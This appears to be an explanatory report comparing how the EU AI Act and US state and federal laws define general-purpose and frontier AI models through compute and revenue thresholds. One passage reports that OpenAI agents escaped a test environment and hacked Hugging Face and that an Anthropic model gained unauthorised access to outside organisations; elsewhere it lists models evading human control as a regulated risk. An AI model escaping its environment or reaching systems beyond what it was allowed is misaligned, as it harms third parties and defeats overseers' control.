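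In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, the Generative AI Profile. It kept the existing definition of an AI system but listed twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggested actions for them under the same four headings. One risk is that a model could make it easier to get information about chemical or biological weapons. Another is "confabulation", or confidently stating falsehoods. A developer can test for both before it knows who its customers will be, because the document starts from risks rather than uses. The profile by Barrett, Newman and colleagues is a similar effort from outside government.

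In its generative AI profile, NIST kept the definition and changed its recommendations to developers, which suggests that the definition was never the main obstacle. But developers don't have to follow the profile. It also covers models based on what they produce, regardless of how capable they are, so it applies to a small image generator as well as to a frontier model.

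## Why did the European Union write separate rules for general-purpose models?

The European Union wrote separate rules for general-purpose models because its first draft based duties on an AI system's purpose, and a large language model has no single purpose. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not cover such models, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. National governments and the European Parliament then spent more than two years trying to add them. The final AI Act has separate rules for systems and models, and the rules for models became enforceable before those for high-risk systems.

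### From intended purpose to general purpose

The 2021 proposal treated an AI system as a product, much as EU law treats a toy or a medical device, and based legal duties on the system's intended purpose. The Commission recognised that a finished system might contain parts from several companies. It left those companies to agree by contract on how to cooperate and made the provider of the finished system responsible for complying with the law.

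Suppose a small firm had built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021. Under the AI Act that the European Commission proposed that year, the firm would have had to answer for the quality of the tool's training data, but only OpenAI knew what most of that data was. Nothing in the proposal required OpenAI to share the information. The firm could have asked for a contract that did, but a large supplier has little reason to agree to one.

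The Council of the EU, where national governments vote (it is separate from the Council of Europe), tried to close this gap in December 2022 by adding the term "general purpose AI system". The term meant a system whose provider intends it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions. Their providers would have had duties close to those for high-risk systems, because somebody might use the systems in high-risk ways.

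The Council's version still described everything as a system, and it had two weaknesses. Its definition of a general-purpose system was broad enough to include a speech recognition program, which does one job in many settings. A provider could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses explicitly and in good faith. OpenAI objected to the general approach anyway, arguing in a September 2022 white paper for EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. That argument is reasonable for uses such as hiring or lending, but it doesn't address dangerous uses that no provider intends.

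OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a week before the Council adopted its text. The Parliament's version, from June 2023, moved the duties to the model itself. It defined a foundation model as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The developer would have had to assess risks, check its training data, document the model, limit its energy use and register it, regardless of what anyone later built with it. These duties would have applied to every foundation model, whether it came from OpenAI or a small start-up.

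France, Germany and Italy opposed separate rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, late in the negotiations. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks came from AI's applications, not the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions. Mistral, then about seven months old, publicly argued for regulating products instead of models. The political agreement of 9 December 2023 was a compromise that gave providers of most models fairly light duties, mainly paperwork, and imposed expensive ones only for the most capable models. The negotiators also left much of the detail to a code of practice, so the three governments got part of what they wanted.

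### What counts as a general-purpose model

The final Act replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Under Article 3(63), which Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page reproduces, such a model must display "significant generality", be able to do a wide range of tasks, and be suitable for integration into other systems or applications. The definition now mentions training on a large amount of data only as an example. The Parliament's definition referred to a model "designed for" generality, while the final one depends on what the model can do, so a developer probably can't avoid it by claiming to have intended a single use.

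This definition contains no number, and developers could reasonably disagree about how many tasks make a wide range. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with an "indicative criterion", which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025), so the final criterion excludes some smaller models that the draft would have covered.

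The 10^23 threshold is still low for language models. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, Mistral Large 4 would pass it after training on about 320 billion tokens, a hundredth of the number it would need to reach 10^25.

The Commission allows for cases where the criterion wrongly includes or excludes a model. The law firm Freshfields gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of tasks too narrow to make a model general-purpose, even if training used more than 10^23 FLOP. A model below that threshold can still qualify if it is general enough, and the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. These guidelines, like the Commission's guidelines on AI systems, do not bind the courts.

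### Duties for all models and extra duties for a few

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, though some open-source models are exempt from the first two:

- keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask for
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

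The duty to inform other companies most directly addresses the gap in the 2021 proposal. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on Large 4 no longer has to rely on Mistral's goodwill to learn what the model can and cannot do. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Besides the four duties, the Act requires providers to find out whether a model is dangerous, but only if the model has "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test would be difficult to apply because a provider would have to compare its model with competitors' models and repeat the comparison whenever a better one came out. The Act therefore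 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has estimated that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses none. The Commission then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

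The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the model.

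DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, may fall just short of 10^25, but the Commission could still designate it for its capabilities or its large number of users.

Under Article 51, the Commission can also amend the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. It would do this through a delegated act, which does not require a new law but which the Parliament or the Council can block.

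Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or do harm. According to the summary in *GPAI models*, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

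These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical or biological weapons. A legal commentary on Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military. The comparison works well for testing, because an engineer can test an engine before anyone chooses the aircraft, but less well for mitigation, because some safeguards, such as chatbot filters, belong to the finished system.

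### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or when a remaining risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the same commentary on Mondaq, the guidance on mitigation includes releasing a model in stages, vetting users, monitoring misuse and restricting publication of the weights.

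Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55 that applies to its models, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

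The Code resembles the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023, but a company that leaves the Code is still bound by the underlying duties, and the Commission can fine it for breaching them.

### General-purpose AI systems

The final Act keeps the Council's 2022 term "general-purpose AI system" but uses it differently. The term now means an AI system that runs on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. It connects the Act's rules for models with its rules for systems, because the same product can trigger both.

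Mistral has duties under Article 53 for the model inside its own chatbot. As provider of the chatbot, it must also make sure users know they are talking to a machine. If an employer can use the chatbot directly to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules may also become relevant. The separate hiring tool built on Mistral's API has a single purpose, so it is not a general-purpose system, but it still contains a general-purpose model.

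The distinction also affects which authority investigates. The AI Office enforces the rules for models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also enforces the rules for AI systems when the same company provides both the system and its model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. So the AI Office would handle Mistral's chatbot, and a national authority would handle the software firm's hiring tool.

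If the firm thinks the fault is in Large 4, it can complain about Mistral to the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a complaint does not decide who is liable, but it can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its first choice and reserves these powers for cases where discussions are not enough. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a further regulation,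 in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission will evaluate models and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the AI Office directly. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks.

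A request for information is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law. The AI Office also has few people for this work. In 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strong enforcement, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

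The EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for duties covering uses such as hiring, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys now start on 2 August 2028.

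From August 2026, the Commission can enforce Mistral's duties for Large 4, but the high-risk duties will not apply to a hiring tool built on it until sixteen months later. The 2021 proposal, by contrast, had rules for high-risk uses and none for models. Some tools may avoid the high-risk duties for much longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that such a hiring system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it.

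The Commission does not appear to have changed either the 10^23 or the 10^25 line by December 2026.

### Disputes over the boundaries

Critics of separate tiers can point to the number of boundaries in the Act. A company can argue that its model is too narrow to be general-purpose, that its training run stayed below 10^25 floating-point operations, or that its product is a system and someone else provided the model. Two nearly identical models could have very different duties because one received slightly more training. Companies also calculate their own training compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which warns that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

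Removing the tiers would not solve the problem, because a legislature that gave every general-purpose model the same duties would have to choose between paperwork that is too light for the most capable models and testing that is too expensive for small ones. Rules based on purpose also have disputed boundaries, since a provider can argue that its software only assists a recruiter and does not affect hiring. The AI Act at least lets the Commission correct a bad result near the 10^25 threshold, by accepting a provider's rebuttal or by designating a model itself. Those powers work only if the AI Office has reliable information, so the open letter's criticism applies better to enforcement than to the use of two tiers.

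The first major public dispute is over a different boundary, the one between testing a model and putting it on the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption.

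The Act's wording gives the lawyers a strong argument. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased research models, and Article 2(8) excludes such research from the whole Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Breaking into another company's servers does not put a model on sale. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

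A Commission official, quoted in Italian in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, gave the opposite view. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it reads the Act broadly and considers that it applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Other parts of the Act give it some support. Providers have to notify the Commission when they know that a model will pass 10^25, which can happen during development, so some rules for the most capable models can apply before a sale. According to the European Commission's explanation of recital 97 in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model usually counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models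 with systemic risk. A developer whose staff use such a model in their daily work might therefore already have duties, although a one-off experiment would be harder to include. If a model involved in an incident was already on sale, the exemption for unreleased models would not help its provider much.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk. A court might eventually have to decide whether the exemption covers a test that gets out of control. An Act with a single tier would face the same question, because Article 2(8) applies to systems as well as models. The exemption comes from treating AI as a product, as the 2021 proposal did, and product law normally regulates little before a product reaches the market.

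## How do American laws and bills define a frontier model?

Most recent American laws and bills define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California, New York and Illinois, this count alone decides which foundation models qualify, whereas the EU treats its threshold of 10^25 as a presumption. The three states also test the company's size, so that the most expensive duties fall on rich developers. Lawmakers reached this formula in about three years, after trying and dropping tests based on a model's abilities, its cost and whether it was derived from another model.

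### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation model" twice. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces both definitions. The main one described a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with such capabilities qualified even if safeguards kept users from reaching them, for example if a chatbot refused every question about pathogens but its model could have answered them.

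To apply that definition, a developer would have to test for each danger and decide what counts as performing well. The order therefore based its reporting duties on an interim test that requires only arithmetic. A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order required the Department of Commerce to replace this test with its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

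The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. It also covered models that the main definition might have missed, since a model trained only on DNA or protein sequences has arguably not learned from broad data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws that followed kept the 10^26 threshold but not the biological one, and they cover only models trained on "a broad data set". A specialised biology model therefore falls outside them, however much compute its developer used.

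### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, applied to "covered models". In the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if it used enough compute that one would reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that amount in 2024. The second test would have kept the law applicable to equally capable models as developers learned to train them with less compute.

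After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly replaced the alternative criterion with an additional one, so that training had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the May version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, while the final version would have excluded more as computing became cheaper. The cost condition had no immediate effect, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million at the time.

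SB 1047 also dealt with models made from other models. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), treats fine-tuning as creating a new covered model if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning would have had the full duties of a developer. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were "covered model derivatives", and copies with less fine-tuning could be too. The developer of the original model would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm.

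A fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, someone who spent $50,000 training away a model's safeguards would have made neither a covered model nor a derivative. This gap was probably a drafting mistake, since cheap removal of safeguards is one of the main ways a released model becomes more dangerous.

*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The next round of state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Lighter duties probably made a simple definition easier to accept, because a company loses less if the law covers its model unnecessarily.

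### California's nested definitions

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), to use its official name, has five definitions that depend on one another:

- An artificial intelligence model is an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs.
- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
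- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

California defines an AI model using the OECD's definition of an AI *system*, so it treats a model as a kind of system, contrary to recital 97 of the EU AI Act. The status of stored weights is clearer than under the OECD's text, because California's act covers risks from the "storage" of a frontier model and requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights".

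SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning that Mistral gave Large 4 would therefore count, but the model is still very unlikely to reach 10^26 operations and meet California's definition of a frontier model.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run in which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The law's protection for whistleblowers can therefore apply before the model is finished, though outsiders would have trouble proving what the company intended.

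The act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Every frontier developer must:

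- publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
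- refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers

Large frontier developers must do more:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk
- include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report, and state how far outside evaluators took part
- send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from using frontier models internally, normally every three months
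- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company

California's duty on internal use applies to some cases that the EU's research exemption leaves uncertain. A large developer that keeps its best model for its own engineers must still assess what could go wrong. However, the transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party.

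### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The act combined the 10^26 compute threshold with the $100 million cost condition from SB 1047. It also covered models produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the compute used to produce them cost more than $5 million.

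Distillation means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one, usually on the larger model's answers. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then $5 million would buy 5 × 10^24, so the original RAISE Act could have covered a distilled model trained with a twentieth of the compute it usually required.

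Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would put broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they replaced the whole article. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines an AI model, a foundation model, a frontier model and a large frontier developer in almost the same words as California does.

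The amendments widened New York's definition by removing the cost condition, so a future model that passes 10^26 operations for $40 million will be a frontier model there. They also removed the clause on distillation, which narrowed the definition, because a small model trained on a frontier model's answers will now normally fall outside the law. The amended text does count modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is usually a separate model with its own weights, so it would be hard to justify adding the larger model's compute to its total.

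New York also dropped a better definition of an AI model. The 2025 text described it as an information system or "component of an information system", which allowed for a model being only one part of a product. The new text uses California's relabelled OECD sentence. Legislators had a good reason to match California, since a company can then use one set of documents to comply with both states' laws, but they also copied the weak part of the definition.

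Other changes removed the original act's ban on large developers deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and to pay a share of the cost of supervision.

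The clause on penalties for failing to file refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. A company could still argue that "large" describes the model, and the act sets no threshold for when a frontier model counts as large.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Like California's law, it uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the computing used for later modifications. The main difference, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is that large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year. New York's amended act and most of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits take effect a year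 later.

Even copied wording differs in small ways. Under an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, giving a third party access to a model mainly for "researching" it does not count as deployment. California makes this exception only for developing or evaluating a model. An outside laboratory studying an unreleased model out of scientific interest would fit the Illinois exception more easily.

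*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because the developers they cover will operate in those states anyway. That is probably right for published documents, since a framework on a website is the same in every state. It is less certain for audits, which only Illinois requires. Legislators elsewhere may also choose different cutoffs, and CSIS lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

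### Federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an "advanced artificial intelligence system". Like South Korea's law, it applies the threshold of 10^26 training operations to systems. This is slightly awkward because the model is only one component of a system, and the developer may add the others without any training.

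In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced a separate, narrower bill on frontier models, H.R. 9925. It was referred to two House committees that day, and a 9 September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

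The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats California's definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model with minor changes. It refers to a 2020 federal law to define "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model", as though the three terms were interchangeable.

The bill differs most from the state laws in how it measures a company's size. It looks at the previous 36 months and combines revenue with spending on AI development:

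- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue.

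The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The federal definition would therefore determine which developers have federal duties, and it could also affect what states can still regulate. If courts read "frontier AI" in the preemption clause as limited to models above the 10^26 compute threshold, states could still write safety rules for models just below it. Under a broader reading, a dangerous model below the threshold might be subject to neither federal nor state frontier rules.

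In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a framework for federal legislation and a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that would regulate Anthropic among other companies. A developer knows more than most legislators about what can be tested, but it also has an interest in duties that it already meets and smaller competitors do not. CSIS found the same core duties in Anthropic's proposal as in the state laws, so the proposal is not obviously lighter than those laws, though its details may still favour the company.

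### A developer with a large model and a small income

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 250 billion active parameters on 64 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 250 billion × 64 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. The start-up then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model. The start-up had $120 million in revenue last year, has spent $1.3 billion of its investors' money on AI development in the past three years, and is not controlled by a larger company.

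In California the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report, but the report does not have to mention catastrophic risk. The start-up also does not have to write a safety framework or describe how it secures its weights. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the start-up has 15 days to report it.

The penalty clause in SB 53 applies only to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish, report or tell the truth, so the Attorney General cannot use it to seek a fine if the start-up ignores its duties. Safety staff who suffer retaliation can still sue, and other laws still apply, but the duty to report incidents seems to have no penalty of its own for a company this size. New York's amended act has the same limitation.

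The original RAISE Act would have treated the start-up more strictly. It defined a large developer as anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. If its training run cost that much, the start-up would have needed a full safety protocol and could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

The FRONTIER Act would also count the start-up as large, because it has passed both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. The start-up would need a framework and a yearly audit, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the federal test requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing would not count as large under the bill, just as it would not under the laws of California and New York.

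California's test for a large frontier developer uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that launches a popular model in January can earn billions before it meets the test the following January. The FRONTIER Act would repeat the calculation on the first day of every month. Both tests include affiliates' revenue, which prevents a rich company from avoiding them by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue.

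### Who can move the line

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations.

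From 2028, New York's new office will publish annual reports recommending changes. The Department of Financial Services can also write rules, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation can generally clarify a statute's definition but not override it. A rule might settle what counts as a "material modification", though it probably could not lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

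The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. The bill also requires the official to take account of more efficient algorithms, which may let developers build dangerous models with less compute. If that happened, it would make sense to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do so.

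| Text | Object | Compute line | Size test | Derivatives | Who may change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Dual-use foundation model | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data (interim) | None | Covers models that are easy to modify for dangerous tasks | Department of Commerce, for the technical conditions |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Covered model | 10^26, plus training cost over $100 million | None beyond training cost | Own category; heavy fine-tuning creates a new covered model | State agency for compute from 2027; legislature for the base dollar amounts |
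| SB 53, California (2025) | Frontier model | 10^26 | Over $500 million yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | Developer's later training counts | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from an agency |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | Frontier model | 10^26, plus training cost over $100 million | Over $100 million total spending on compute | Covers distilled models costing over $5 million | Legislature |
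| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Frontier model | 10^26 | Over $500 million yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | Developer's later training counts; no clause on distillation | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from an office |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier model | 10^26 | Separate tier for large frontier developers | Developer's later training counts | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, 2026) | Frontier model | 10^26 | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | Developer's later training counts | Congress; Under Secretary of Commerce may only raise the lines |

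## Do compute thresholds pick out the most dangerous models?

Compute thresholds pick out the models that took the most computation to train, but this is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. It was a better guide when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. By 2026 they had several other ways to improve models, and some of the most capable models fell below the 10^26 threshold in American state law. The best defence of these thresholds is that they were meant as a first filter, but that is more true of the EU's rules than of the American ones.

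### The case for counting operations

Counting operations requires only arithmetic and honest records, whereas testing for a dangerous ability requires a finished model and skilled testers.

The count is also related to a model's ability. Researchers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as developers increase parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats scaling laws as the basis for compute thresholds, which it describes as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

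Another advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute long before it has test results, because it has to reserve chips and choose the size of the model and its data before a large run begins. The developer can then prepare for its legal duties months ahead, and a regulator can hear about the model before anyone uses it.

A high threshold also spares small developers, because few of them can afford to reach it. A run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to regulate systems that pose risks to society as a whole without burdening everyone else who works on AI.

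Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), where they recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. What the developer should do about those models then depends on other evidence.

Governor Newsom was more doubtful when he vetoed SB 1047 that year. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and the number of computations at all, or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the number of computations for its threshold.

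### How many models will pass the thresholds?

A compute threshold is useful only if most models fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 (estimated) | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
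| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They did not simply extend the past count of models. They estimated how much computing power would exist and then divided it among models, in four steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI. Past data on training suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and another researcher's forecast suggested 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1 times a year. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.
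2. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research experiments.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of it.
4. They estimated what share of each year's training compute the largest run would take. If one run takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it takes 5%, twenty could.

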